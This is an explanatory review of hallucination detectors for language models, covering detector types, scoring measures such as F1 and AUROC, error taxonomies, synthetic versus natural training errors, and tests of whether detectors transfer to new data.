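# Do hallucination detectors built from hand-written error taxonomies cover and transfer to real use?

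## What a hallucination detector does and how it is scored

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false, or that its source text or the user's input does not support. Language models write by predicting which words are likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), whose *OpenHalDet* benchmark compares detection methods, describe hallucinated text as grammatical and coherent but lacking factual accuracy or verifiable evidence. They add that, without extra assumptions, nobody can guarantee that a model won't hallucinate.

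A hallucination detector is a program that scores how likely a model's output is to contain a hallucination. The model that produced the output is called the generator. Developers use detectors to withhold doubtful answers, check answers drawn from retrieved documents, and stop AI agents before they act on a mistake.

### One source and three answers

Suppose a generator receives a note about an invented ferry: "The Orrin ferry began service in 1974. It carries up to 40 passengers and does not run in January." A user asks what the ferry can carry. The answer "up to 40 passengers" is faithful to the note. The answer "up to 60 passengers" contains an intrinsic error because it contradicts the note. The answer "up to 40 passengers and six cars" contains an extrinsic error because it adds a claim that the note neither supports nor contradicts.

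Checking an answer against the note doesn't establish whether it is true. The operator may have refitted the boat since the note was written, so that it now takes 60 passengers and six cars. In that case "60" is true although it is unfaithful to the note, and the faithful answer, "40", is false. The definition of hallucination above covers both unfaithful and false answers, but a detector given only the note can catch only the unfaithful ones. Test builders also have to choose which kind to test for. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) checks models' answers against facts from authoritative publications, and contrasts this with tests that look for contradictions of a model's input or training data.

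Half of the answer with the six cars is fine. Because a response can be only partly wrong, some detectors score single sentences, names or facts. Others give one score to the whole response. Li and colleagues use whole responses, arguing that smaller units are hard to define consistently across tasks as different as summaries, computer code and arithmetic. As a result, a response with one bad clause gets the same label as a response that is wrong throughout.

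### What goes in and what comes out

Formally, a detector is a function of the input and the generator's answer. In Li and colleagues' formulation, it returns 0 if the answer agrees in meaning with a truthful response and 1 if it does not. In practice, most detectors return a score, and whoever runs them picks the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Detectors differ in what information they need.

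The most direct way to build a hallucination detector is to train a classifier on answers labelled as hallucinated or sound. The classifier takes the source, the question and the answer as input and returns the probability of hallucination, either for the whole answer or for each word. It needs the source document to judge faithfulness, but it does not need access to the generator's internals. Which errors it can recognise depends heavily on those labelled in its training data, which often follow a list of types that researchers wrote beforehand.

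An entailment model (also called an NLI model, for "natural language inference") is a more general classifier that judges whether one text follows from another. Used as a detector, it checks a sentence of the answer against the source, so it can't run without a source. It typically returns probabilities for three outcomes: the sentence follows from the source, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the ferry note, a good entailment model assigns most of the probability to "contradicts" for "the ferry carries up to 60 passengers" and to "neither" for "the ferry carries six cars". The "contradicts" outcome roughly corresponds to intrinsic errors, and "neither" to extrinsic errors. A simple detector raises an alarm whenever the probability that the sentence follows is too low.

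Developers can also give a general language model a definition of hallucination and ask it for a verdict or a number. If the prompt includes the source, the model can check faithfulness; otherwise it relies on what it learned in training. The generator can also judge its own output. Li and colleagues include one method in which the generator states its confidence, and another in which it labels its own answer true or false and the detector uses the probability of "False" as the score.

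Judge models also produce many of the labels against which researchers score detectors. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reference answers and had it label every response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. A detector in real use has no reference answers. When the judge mislabels a response, a detector that classified it correctly is scored as wrong.

A different idea is to put the same question to the generator several times and see whether the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, an early method of this sort, tests whether the extra samples support or contradict the main answer. Semantic entropy puts samples that mean the same thing into one group and measures how widely the generator spreads its probability over the groups:

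H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of probability in group k. Take ten equally weighted samples about the ferry, with no note to read from. If nine of them give 40 passengers and one gives 60, H is about 0.33. If they split evenly over five different capacities, H is ln 5, about 1.61, and an alarm is likely. The method needs no source document or labelled errors. But a generator that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets an entropy of zero, the score least likely to raise an alarm. Sampling is also slow, because every check requires several more generations.

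Perplexity is a related score that takes less computation than the entropy scores, because it uses only one answer and the probabilities that the generator assigned to the words in it. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, cite earlier work in which both kinds of score rose and fell with the length of the text, which skews comparisons between scores.

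A probe is a small classifier that estimates the probability of hallucination from some of the generator's activations, the numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it reads a prompt and writes an answer. The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Dubanowska and colleagues built both logistic regression probes and more complex ones on open models from the Llama family. A probe doesn't need to be given the source document separately, because the activations already reflect whatever the generator read. It does need labelled answers for training, and it may learn to use any feature that happens to separate the hallucinated answers from the others. In one case that Dubanowska and colleagues cite, negating the test sentences reduced the accuracy of SAPLMA, a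 well-known probe, to chance.

| Kind of detector | Receives | Returns | Source document | Generator's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Source, question, answer | Probability for the answer or for each word | Needed to judge faithfulness | Not needed |
| Entailment model | Source and one sentence of the answer | Probabilities that the sentence follows, contradicts, or neither | Needed | Not needed |
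| General model as judge | Question and answer, often the source | A verdict or a number | Needed to judge faithfulness | Not needed |
| Comparison of samples | Several answers to one prompt | A measure of disagreement | Not needed | Not needed, though some versions use word probabilities |
| Probe | Activations | A probability | Not needed | Needed |

Access to the model often determines which detectors can be used. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet gets its text and sometimes its word probabilities, so they can't use probes unless they run the same text through an open model. Li and colleagues ran 16 methods on 17 datasets and found that more access raised the best scores a detector could reach but did not make the gains dependable.

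### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers score a detector by running it on labeled answers and comparing its alarms with the labels. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a hallucination, and the threshold is set so that the detector raises 25 alarms.

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| No alarm | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinations that set off an alarm: 15 of 20, or 0.75. Anyone can push one of them up at the cost of the other by moving the threshold, so many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

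F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67

F1 does not count the 70 sound answers that the detector correctly left alone. Plain accuracy does, and comes to 85 of 100, but a detector that never raises an alarm would score 80. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the recall on hallucinated answers (0.75) with the share of sound answers that pass without an alarm (70 of 80, or 0.875), which gives 0.81. A detector that never raises an alarm, or always raises one, scores 0.50.

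All these measures describe a detector at one threshold. AUROC (AUC in some papers) describes how well its raw scores rank outputs. It is the chance that a random hallucinated output scores higher than a random sound one, and guessing gives 0.5. In the same table, 20 hallucinated and 80 sound answers make 1,600 pairs. The detector flagged only the hallucinated answer in 15 × 70 = 1,050 pairs, so it ranked those correctly, and only the sound answer in 5 × 10 = 50 pairs, which it ranked the wrong way round. In the other 500, both answers fell on the same side of the threshold, so the table does not show which scored higher. Counting each of those as half gives 1,300 of 1,600, or 0.81, the same as the balanced accuracy. The detector may have ranked all 500 correctly or none of them, so the AUROC calculated from the raw scores could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.97.

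The measures can therefore disagree badly, as they do in published results. Dubanowska and colleagues re-examined ReDeEP, a detector that reads a generator's attention patterns and inner layers, on RAGTruth, a dataset of model answers in which human annotators labelled the hallucinations. On the answers in which Llama-2 7B turned structured data into prose, ReDeEP had a precision of 0.79, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.77, but its AUROC was 0.40, worse than guessing. Annotators had found hallucinations in more than four fifths of those answers, so even answers flagged at random would usually contain one.

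F1 scores can also mislead because papers compute them in more than one way. In the same comparison, SAPLMA has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.82, which gives an F1 of 0.90 by the formula above, but the published figure is 0.45. That fits a version of F1 that averages the score for hallucinated answers with the score for sound ones, which is zero here because SAPLMA flagged every answer. ReDeEP's F1 of 0.77, in the same column, fits the ordinary formula.

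### How often current models answer wrongly

Denominators need the same care when a test scores the generator. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The figure comes from AA-Omniscience v1.1, a set of 3,000 factual questions that, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers once and without tools.

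A grading model sorts the answers into four groups. Jackson and colleagues, who designed the original test at the firm, illustrate them with a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page then defines the rate as

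incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator. Astra therefore gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to get fully right, which is a much smaller share of all 3,000. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 11%. Its wrong answers were thus 11% of the remaining 42%, or under 5% of all questions. The rate varies widely between models, and Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had a rate of 4%.

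The rate measures a model's tendency to guess. In the original test, guessing went against instructions, because Jackson and colleagues told every model to answer only if confident. The rate is a poor estimate of how often a deployed product hallucinates, because the questions are deliberately hard, and for the October 2026 version Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy. The models are also given no source document, so the test does not measure faithfulness to one.

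### Coverage and transfer

Precision, recall and AUROC all depend on which errors the hallucinated answers in the test set contain. Researchers often choose these errors using an error taxonomy, a written list of hallucination types with definitions, and then label or create examples that match it. A detector that scores well on such a set may not score well on other data. One of Dubanowska and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth, partly because of the dataset's mix of tasks. The same kind of probe, also trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.51 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

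A detector can do well on a test set and still fail in real use for two reasons. The list of error types may leave out errors that occur, which is a problem of coverage, or the detector's score on one set of errors may not hold on another, which is a problem of transfer. Checking for these two problems takes different evidence.

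## How error taxonomies are written and turned into detectors

A detector's coverage and transfer both depend on how researchers list types of error and collect examples of each. They usually start by reading model outputs. For *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) read news summaries by several models and noted the errors. Most involved names, numbers or pronouns, while wrong negations and violations of common sense were rarer. The researchers used this short list to build FactCC, a classifier trained to check a summary sentence against the article.

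They could have used finer categories, for example by separating a quotation attributed to the wrong person from a sentence with the wrong subject. They decided against it because such a taxonomy would assume that models reason about text as people do. Other researchers have made much longer lists, and the later HAD detector uses 11 types.

### Writing definitions and checking them

Each named error needs a definition that other people can apply. Researchers usually test their definitions on a small sample first. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, ran two pilot studies with their annotators before the main one. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, wrote instructions that crowd workers could follow without training in linguistics, and admitted only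 workers who scored above 85% on a test. They also added artificial errors to the task to check that the workers were paying attention.

Several people then label the same outputs independently, and the researchers measure how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters them when errors are rare. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 sentences, but only 5 of the flagged sentences are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so their raw agreement is 90%. Two people flagging 10% of sentences at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

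κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Fleiss's kappa, which most of the studies below use, extends the idea to more than two annotators.

Annotators usually agree less when they have to name the type of error as well as spot it. Pagnoni and colleagues had three workers judge whether each of 4,942 summary sentences was factual and, if it wasn't, name the type of error. Kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual, and 0.39 for the type of error on sentences that all three had judged not factual.

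When a type is rare or annotators keep confusing it with another, researchers can merge types or rewrite the definitions. *FRSUM* (2022) folds three of Pagnoni and colleagues' seven types into "Other" because they seldom appeared in the summaries under study. Researchers also commonly split types. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) separates true additions from false ones, which older labels put in a single class. Both decisions suit the outputs being studied. A type that is rare in news summaries from 2022 may be common in another product, and a detector trained on the merged list has no separate label for it.

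### Ways of dividing errors

Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misstate the source, and extrinsic ones, which add to it. One of their examples is an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A model called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office, but not that Khan had held it. Another model dated the election to 2016. The date is correct, but it is extrinsic because the article gives no year.

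Three trained annotators marked such spans in 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Four models wrote 500 each, and the other 500 were the introductory sentences that journalists had written for the same articles. Counting only words that all three annotators marked, between 73% and 79% of each model's summaries contained a hallucination. So did 76.9% of the journalists' sentences, mostly because they contained facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. A detector that learns from these labels will therefore flag sentences that the BBC published. This may suit a user who needs summaries to stay strictly within the document, but the flags are a poor guide to whether a summary is true. Most of the models' additions were nevertheless wrong. For the best model, all three annotators accepted only about 11% of the hallucinated summaries as true.

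Pagnoni and colleagues divided errors by their linguistic role. Their scheme, usually called FRANK after the dataset, has seven error types in three groups. It draws on frame semantics, a theory that describes a sentence as an event or state with participants and circumstances. The note about the ferry can again serve as an example: "The Orrin ferry began service in 1974. It carries up to 40 passengers and does not run in January."

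| Group | Type | An error about the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | Predicate (the verb or relation is wrong) | The ferry ended service in 1974. |
| Within one statement | Entity (a main participant or its attribute is wrong) | The ferry carries up to 60 passengers. |
| Within one statement | Circumstance (time, place or manner is wrong) | The ferry does not run in June. |
| Between statements | Coreference (a pronoun points to the wrong thing or to nothing) | The ferry began service in 1974. She carries up to 40 passengers. |
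| Between statements | Discourse link (the connection is wrong) | The ferry does not run in January because it carries only 40 passengers. |
| Not verifiable | Out of article | The ferry also carries six cars. |
| Not verifiable | Grammar (too garbled to mean anything) | The ferry carries have January begun. |

The annotators could choose "other", and did so for only about 1% of errors. Pagnoni and colleagues took this as evidence that the typology is complete. It is good evidence for the summaries they studied, which came from nine pre-2021 model-and-dataset combinations on two collections of news articles. Even for these, the figure probably makes the typology look slightly more complete than it is, because it leaves out cases in which all three annotators chose different types, and these are likely to include errors that fit no type well. Agreement on types was also limited (kappa of 0.39),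 so annotators may have assigned some poorly fitting errors to the closest type instead of "other".

Both schemes require a source document, which many chatbot answers don't have. A survey by Zhang and colleagues therefore sorts errors by whether they contradict the user's input, the model's earlier text, or established facts about the world. Another survey, by Huang and colleagues, separates conflicts with facts from unfaithfulness to the input. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object in *HalluLens* that both surveys confuse hallucination with factuality. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or prompt, so they don't count a false answer that agrees with outdated training data. Hallucinations and factual errors also have different remedies, since declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations without adding to its knowledge.

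The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because developers seldom publish their training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by writing questions from Wikipedia pages, which they assume are in every large model's training data, and by asking about things that do not exist. In a test of 5,000 of the Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o declined to answer only 4% and was wrong on 45% of those it answered. Llama-3.1-405B, also from 2024, declined 57% and was wrong on 27% of the rest. The scheme counts refusals and wrong answers as separate faults, whereas a plain accuracy score would combine them.

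*HalluLens* also changes the meaning of two older terms. It uses "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data and "intrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the input, including content that the input does not support. The six cars are therefore an extrinsic error under Maynez and colleagues' scheme but can be an intrinsic one under *HalluLens*. The table below sorts three answers under each scheme, again supposing that the ferry now takes 60 passengers and six cars.

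| Scheme | "60 passengers", given the note | "40 passengers and six cars", given the note | "40 passengers", from outdated training data, with no note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic, though true | Extrinsic | Outside the scheme |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Entity error | Out of article | Outside the scheme |
| Input, context or fact | Conflicts with input | Conflicts with fact, and with input if additions count | Conflicts with fact |
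| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Intrinsic, if unsupported additions count | False, but no hallucination |

### From a list to training data

To train a detector from a list of error types, developers need thousands of labelled examples. They can get these by corrupting good text with rules, asking a model to write something false, or labelling natural errors, which are errors a model made while trying to do its task.

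Kryściński and colleagues used rules to create training examples for their classifier. Their program picks a random sentence from a news article and treats it as a claim in a summary. It labels the claim consistent with the article if the sentence is unchanged, or if it is paraphrased by using Google's translation service to translate it into another language and back. To make inconsistent claims, the program swaps a name, number or pronoun, or adds or removes a negation. It also drops or repeats words at random in both kinds of example to make the classifier more robust to clumsy text.

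In the sentence "It carries up to 40 passengers and does not run in January", the negation rule removes "not" and produces "does run in January". The number rule replaces a number with another from the same document and treats dates as numbers, so it could produce a believable mistake, "does not run in 1974", or an implausible one, "carries up to 1974 passengers". The name rule does not apply because the sentence contains no names, and the pronoun rule, which is for words such as "his" and "her", does not change "it".

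Rules that swap names and numbers always take the replacements from the document, so they produce only intrinsic errors and cannot add outside details. *CLIFF* (2021), a method for training better summarizers, includes plain name swaps because over 55% of the intrinsic errors its annotators found contained named entities. To get around the limit, it also blanks out part of a sentence and has a model fill the gap. For example, an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" becomes one found in a field in South Yorkshire, or found dead in London.

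Rules can generate and label training examples with little effort. Kryściński and colleagues used them to produce just over a million examples, about half of them inconsistent, and trained FactCC on these. They then tested it on 503 sentences from real model summaries, which they had labelled themselves, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 74%. The same base model scored about 52%, close to chance, when they trained it on either of two general datasets, one for entailment and one for fact-checking. Training on synthetic errors therefore did help the model detect natural ones. Most of FactCC's mistakes, however, involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily. Kryściński and colleagues had included this error type in their original list, but it was missing from the training data because they could not see how to write it as rules.

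Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, a different group from the one behind OpenHalDet, had a model write the errors. Their prompt tells ChatGPT to act as a "hallucination answer generator" and supplies a passage, a question and the right answer. It then describes four patterns, with examples. For the ferry sentence, the question might be "How many passengers does the Orrin ferry carry?" and the right answer "up to 40". The patterns could then give:

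- A contradiction of the passage: "up to 60".
- A misunderstanding of the question: "since 1974".
- An answer that is too general or too specific: "some passengers".
- A faulty inference from the passage: "up to 440 a year", from multiplying 40 by the eleven months in which the ferry runs.

The third of these is odd because the note fully supports "some passengers". The answer is unhelpful but contains no hallucination in the usual sense. A detector trained on such examples may learn to treat vague answers as false.

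ChatGPT writes two wrong answers to each question, one from a single full prompt and one from instructions given piece by piece in a conversation. Given a new prompt, it then picks the better of the two for the dataset, a step meant to keep the errors that are hardest to spot. The wrong answers can also be at most about five words longer than the right ones. Li, Cheng and colleagues made 30,000 examples this way, split evenly between question answering, dialogue and summaries. For dialogue and summaries, they used different patterns, taken from earlier taxonomies.

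This method can produce a wider range of errors than swaps can, including extrinsic errors, misread questions and bad reasoning, all in fluent text. But Li, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how well ChatGPT follows complicated instructions. Also, errors that a model generates on request, when given the right answer, may not resemble those it makes when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

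Labelling natural errors avoids that problem but costs far more. For another part of HaluEval, thirty annotators labelled 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests, with three annotators per response. They marked 977 responses (19.5%) as containing a hallucination, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81. Li, Cheng and colleagues had ChatGPT answer each request three times and kept the requests whose answers differed most, because earlier work suggested that hallucinations are common in such cases. The 19.5% is therefore not an estimate of ChatGPT's general hallucination rate, and the sample probably underrepresents mistakes that a model repeats every time.

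Labels from crowd workers can also be too unreliable to use. Kryściński and colleagues tried to collect a larger test set with crowd workers but gave up because the workers agreed too little. In a separate trial on 100 sentences, workers judged whether a claim was consistent with its article. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.16, which rose to 0.25 when they could see passages highlighted by a version of FactCC.

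### FAVA, a pipeline from list to detector

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) carried out all these steps in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*. Their detector, FAVA, checks answers to questions that call for factual knowledge. It marks each error, names its type and proposes a correction where possible. The models date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, but the project clearly shows how a taxonomy shapes a detector.

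The taxonomy builds on earlier error lists for summaries and simplified text, and on a pilot with nine experts in natural language processing, run to find errors those lists missed. It has six types, three for statements that contradict evidence from the web and three for statements that nobody can verify. It excludes errors of common sense, arithmetic and logic.

To get training data, Mishra and colleagues took about 30,000 Wikipedia passages and had ChatGPT rewrite each in a random genre, such as a blog post, a news report or a tweet. They added 5,000 passages based on question-and-answer pairs. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then inserted errors into the passages and tagged each error with its type. The models inserted one type at a time because, in early trials, ChatGPT had confused the types when inserting several at once. A program then turned the tagged passages into training pairs. The input is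 the corrupted text without tags, and the target is the same text with every error tagged and, where possible, corrected.

Human judges scored a sample of 50 examples from 0 to 2 on whether the errors fitted the definitions and on whether they were realistic. The averages were 1.66 for fit and 1.36 for realism, compared with 1.1 and 0.9 for errors that a model had inserted all at once. So even with the better method, a fair share of the synthetic errors were not very realistic.

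FAVA has two parts. A retriever finds the five Wikipedia passages most relevant to the answer. An editor, a Llama2-Chat 7B model trained on the synthetic pairs, then reads the answer alongside those passages and outputs it with tags and corrections added.

For the test, Mishra and colleagues used natural errors from the responses of ChatGPT, Llama2-Chat 7B and Llama2-Chat 70B to 200 requests. They trained twenty students to mark the errors, and two students read each response. The two agreed in 75.1% of cases on whether a sentence contained an error, and in 60.3% on its exact type. The table compares the errors in the training data with those the students found in the 70B model's responses, and gives FAVA's F1 score for each error type on those responses.

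| Type | Meaning | Share of training errors | Share of natural errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | One wrong name, date or similar item | 21.2% | 55.7% | 57.3 |
| Relation | A wrong verb, preposition or adjective | 19.9% | 2.8% | 34.5 |
| Sentence | A whole statement that the evidence contradicts | 15.3% | 19.9% | 27.7 |
| Invented | Something that does not exist | 14.6% | 9.5% | 52.2 |
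| Subjective | An opinion with no general validity | 14.1% | 5.8% | 31.3 |
| Unverifiable | A factual claim for which the web has no evidence | 14.9% | 6.3% | 43.4 |

Each error type in the taxonomy makes up a similar share of the training data, whereas more than half of the natural errors were of one type. Relation errors were about seven times as common in training as in the model's answers. The natural shares are uncertain because the paper reports conflicting figures. Across all three models, entity errors make up 48.3% of the total in the main text but 28.4% in an appendix table, where unverifiable statements make up 40.3%.

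FAVA's overall F1 for naming error types was 48.1 on ChatGPT's answers and 47.2 on the 70B model's. GPT-4, with a prompt that described the six types, scored 34.2 and 42.5. The comparison somewhat favours FAVA, because Mishra and colleagues did not give GPT-4 the retrieved passages, to save money. ChatGPT, used as a detector with the passages, scored 24.4 and 27.8. When detectors only had to say whether a sentence contained any error, FAVA's F1 rose to about 80 on both models' answers, compared with 61 and 74 for GPT-4.

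Like the students, FAVA was thus much better at finding errors than at classifying them. In ChatGPT's answers, FAVA's F1 for invented things was only 16.7. Mishra and colleagues explain that showing that something does not exist can require searching many documents, and FAVA reads five. FAVA's corrections helped a little, raising an automatic score for the share of supported facts in biographies written by ChatGPT from 66.7 to 70.0.

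### Datasets that disagree about the same summaries

Every project so far used its own error list and its own annotators. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine such datasets so they could be compared. The kappas it lists range from 0.34, for one set of crowd labels, to 0.81, for a dataset labelled by two authors and three graduate students. It lists no kappa for three of the nine datasets.

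These figures are hard to rank because some annotators judged words and others whole summaries, and some chose between two labels and others between nine. Tang and colleagues' list also differs from the original papers. It gives 0.53 for FRANK, but Pagnoni and colleagues reported 0.58 and 0.39. It gives 0.80 for the labels of Maynez and colleagues, who reported 0.67 to 0.73.

To compare error types, Tang and colleagues had to merge the schemes. They classified each error by whether it is intrinsic or extrinsic, and by whether it lies in a noun phrase or in a predicate, meaning the verb and the words close to it. This gave four types, and they added two more for sentences that are wrong throughout. They dropped errors in the links between sentences, which were rare and had no label in most of the datasets. They also decided that one dataset's labels for additions, omissions and repetitions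 were unrelated to factual consistency, and counted summaries with only those errors as consistent.

FRANK was the hardest scheme to convert. Tang and colleagues found both intrinsic and extrinsic errors among its entity errors, which should all be intrinsic because FRANK has a separate type for content from outside the article. When they checked samples by hand, they judged more than 90% of their conversions correct. They attributed several of the remaining cases to the original annotators confusing intrinsic with extrinsic errors.

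Some summaries appeared in more than one dataset, and 100 of them were labelled consistent with the source article in one dataset but not in another. Tang and colleagues settled all 100 conflicts by their own judgement. Of these, 98 were between FRANK and the dataset from Maynez and colleagues. FRANK contains only 1,000 summaries of the BBC articles that both datasets used, so the two disagreed about whether there was any error in at least 9.8% of the summaries they shared.

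The two datasets diverged even more on error types, with very different proportions of extrinsic noun-phrase errors and intrinsic predicate errors for the same set of model summaries. *CLIFF*'s annotators found mostly extrinsic noun-phrase errors in summaries by BART, a 2019 model, while a dataset by Goyal and Durrett had more intrinsic errors.

Part of the explanation may be how researchers combine votes. Maynez and colleagues' results count a word as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked it, while Pagnoni and colleagues went by the majority, so two votes out of three count as an error only under the second rule. The material also matters, since *FEQA* (2020) reports that people agree less about faithfulness when summaries rephrase the article heavily, as the one-sentence BBC summaries do, than when they copy most of it.

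### What conflicting labels do to a detector

Random labeling mistakes limit the scores a detector can reach. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 outputs contain a hallucination and that annotators mislabel 10% of each group. They label 180 of the 200 correctly and mislabel 80 sound outputs as hallucinated, so 260 outputs carry that label. A perfect detector flags the 200 real cases, but only 180 of them count as correct, so its measured precision is 0.90 and its measured recall is 180 / 260, or 0.69. A comparison of two good detectors on this test could easily favor the one that copies the annotators' mistakes. Random mistakes do less harm in training, since they partly cancel out over many examples.

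Systematic differences between annotators do not cancel out. If one group of annotators accepts background knowledge and another rejects it, a detector trained on the first group's labels learns to let true additions pass. It will miss many "errors" in the second group's test and score lower, even though it does what it was trained to do. A detector's score can therefore drop between two datasets because the errors changed or because the definition of an error changed. Training on both datasets doesn't solve the problem. If the same summary appears in both with opposite labels, the output that minimises the usual training loss is 0.5, so whether the detector flags the summary depends on the threshold its operator sets.

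Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, trained detectors on ten datasets with human labels. They reduced the datasets' various error schemes to five types: predicate, entity, circumstance, coreference and addition. They kept the list short partly because labelling standards varied so much between datasets that they expected finer types to be noisier. They trained one Llama3-8B model only to classify summaries as consistent or inconsistent, and another to identify the error types as well, where labels existed. Adding the type labels raised the average score on four test datasets from 73.4 to 73.9.

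On dialogue summaries, Xu and colleagues' best model named exactly the right set of error types for about 16% of the faulty summaries. When only one of the predicted types had to be right, the best score was 85%. Training hurt the detection of one type, additions. The model trained on human labels had an F1 of 21.9 on these, while ChatGPT, given only the definition in a prompt, reached 45.1. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the different annotation standards of the datasets they combined.

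Scores for single error types need the same caution, because a detector's recall can differ widely between collections even when the type has the same name. Tang and colleagues measured how many extrinsic noun-phrase errors various detectors caught in two collections of news summaries. QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers from the summary and the article, caught 72% in one collection and 41% in the other. A plain ChatGPT prompt caught 63% in the first and 74% in the second.

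## The view that detectors built from a taxonomy transfer

Many researchers expect detectors built from error lists to work well beyond their training data, despite the uneven scores so far. Their first argument is that natural examples are hard to collect, because errors are rare in many settings and finding them takes people who know the subject. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts checked 1,161 peer reviews of machine learning papers against the papers and found only 20 hallucinations. The project's taxonomy has 205 types of error, so collecting 100 natural examples of each type at the rate found would mean checking about 1.2 million reviews, even if all the types were equally common.

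Developers with a written list of error types can skip that search. They can ask a model for as many examples of a rare type as of a common one, and they already know each example's label because they chose the error. In *Mycelium*, a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) list this control over types and proportions as an advantage of synthetic data, but warn that scores on such data may not carry over to natural errors.

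The case for transfer also depends on what a detector learns. One trained only on altered numbers can do well by checking numbers. If the training data also includes invented names, reversed claims, overstatements and wrong dates, comparing every claim with the evidence becomes simpler than learning a separate shortcut for each type of error. A detector that learns to do this should also catch errors outside the taxonomy. Researchers test this by leaving some errors out of the training data, such as all those of one type or all those written by one model.

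### Leaving out a pattern, a model or a dataset

In an early test at Amazon, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) trained detectors for chatbot conversations (*Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*). They took 1,000 sound replies from each of three datasets: OpenDialKG (talk about films, books, sport and music), ReDial (film recommendations) and SalesBot (small talk that turns into a request for a service). They wrote three error patterns by hand: a wrong entity, irrelevant content and a nonsensical reply.

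In one example, a user asks what "3x" means in the song title "Yeah 3x". The accurate reply names Chris Brown as the singer, gives the year 2010 and admits to not knowing the meaning. The wrong-entity version credits the song to the basketball player LeBron James, and the irrelevant version explains that 3x means three times in mathematics. The "nonsensical" version only drops the admission, so everything in it also appears in the accurate reply.

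A language model wrote three candidates for each reply and pattern, using a description, one example and a set of style rules. The same model then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for how hallucinated and how plausible they were, and the pipeline kept the best. Without the style rules, hallucinated replies might be longer or more formal than sound ones, and a detector could learn length or tone instead of errors. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the rules by reading batches of sound replies, describing their style and merging the descriptions into a short list.

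Xie and colleagues repeated this with six models from the Claude 3, Llama 2 and Mixtral families and trained a small classifier, RoBERTa, on each model's errors. The classifier averaged an F1 of 0.938 when the same model had written the training and test errors. The six models, prompted as detectors, averaged 0.613.

One test of generalisation measured F1 on a pattern left out of training. Each cell shows the F1 score with the pattern in the training data, followed by the score without it.

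| Pattern | OpenDialKG | ReDial | SalesBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | 0.858 → 0.451 | 0.849 → 0.719 | 0.932 → 0.751 |
| Nonsensical reply | 0.932 → 0.932 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.978 → 0.975 |
| Irrelevant content | 0.947 → 0.931 | 0.975 → 0.951 | 0.987 → 0.977 |

Leaving nonsensical replies out of the training data hardly hurt detection of them as long as irrelevant replies were included, and vice versa, probably because the two look alike. Wrong entities resemble neither, and scores on them dropped sharply when they were left out. This drop matters in practice because entity errors made up more than half of the natural errors in the 70B model's responses that students labelled for Mishra and colleagues. Training on a mixture of errors from several models raised F1 on unseen wrong entities to between 0.76 and 0.82.

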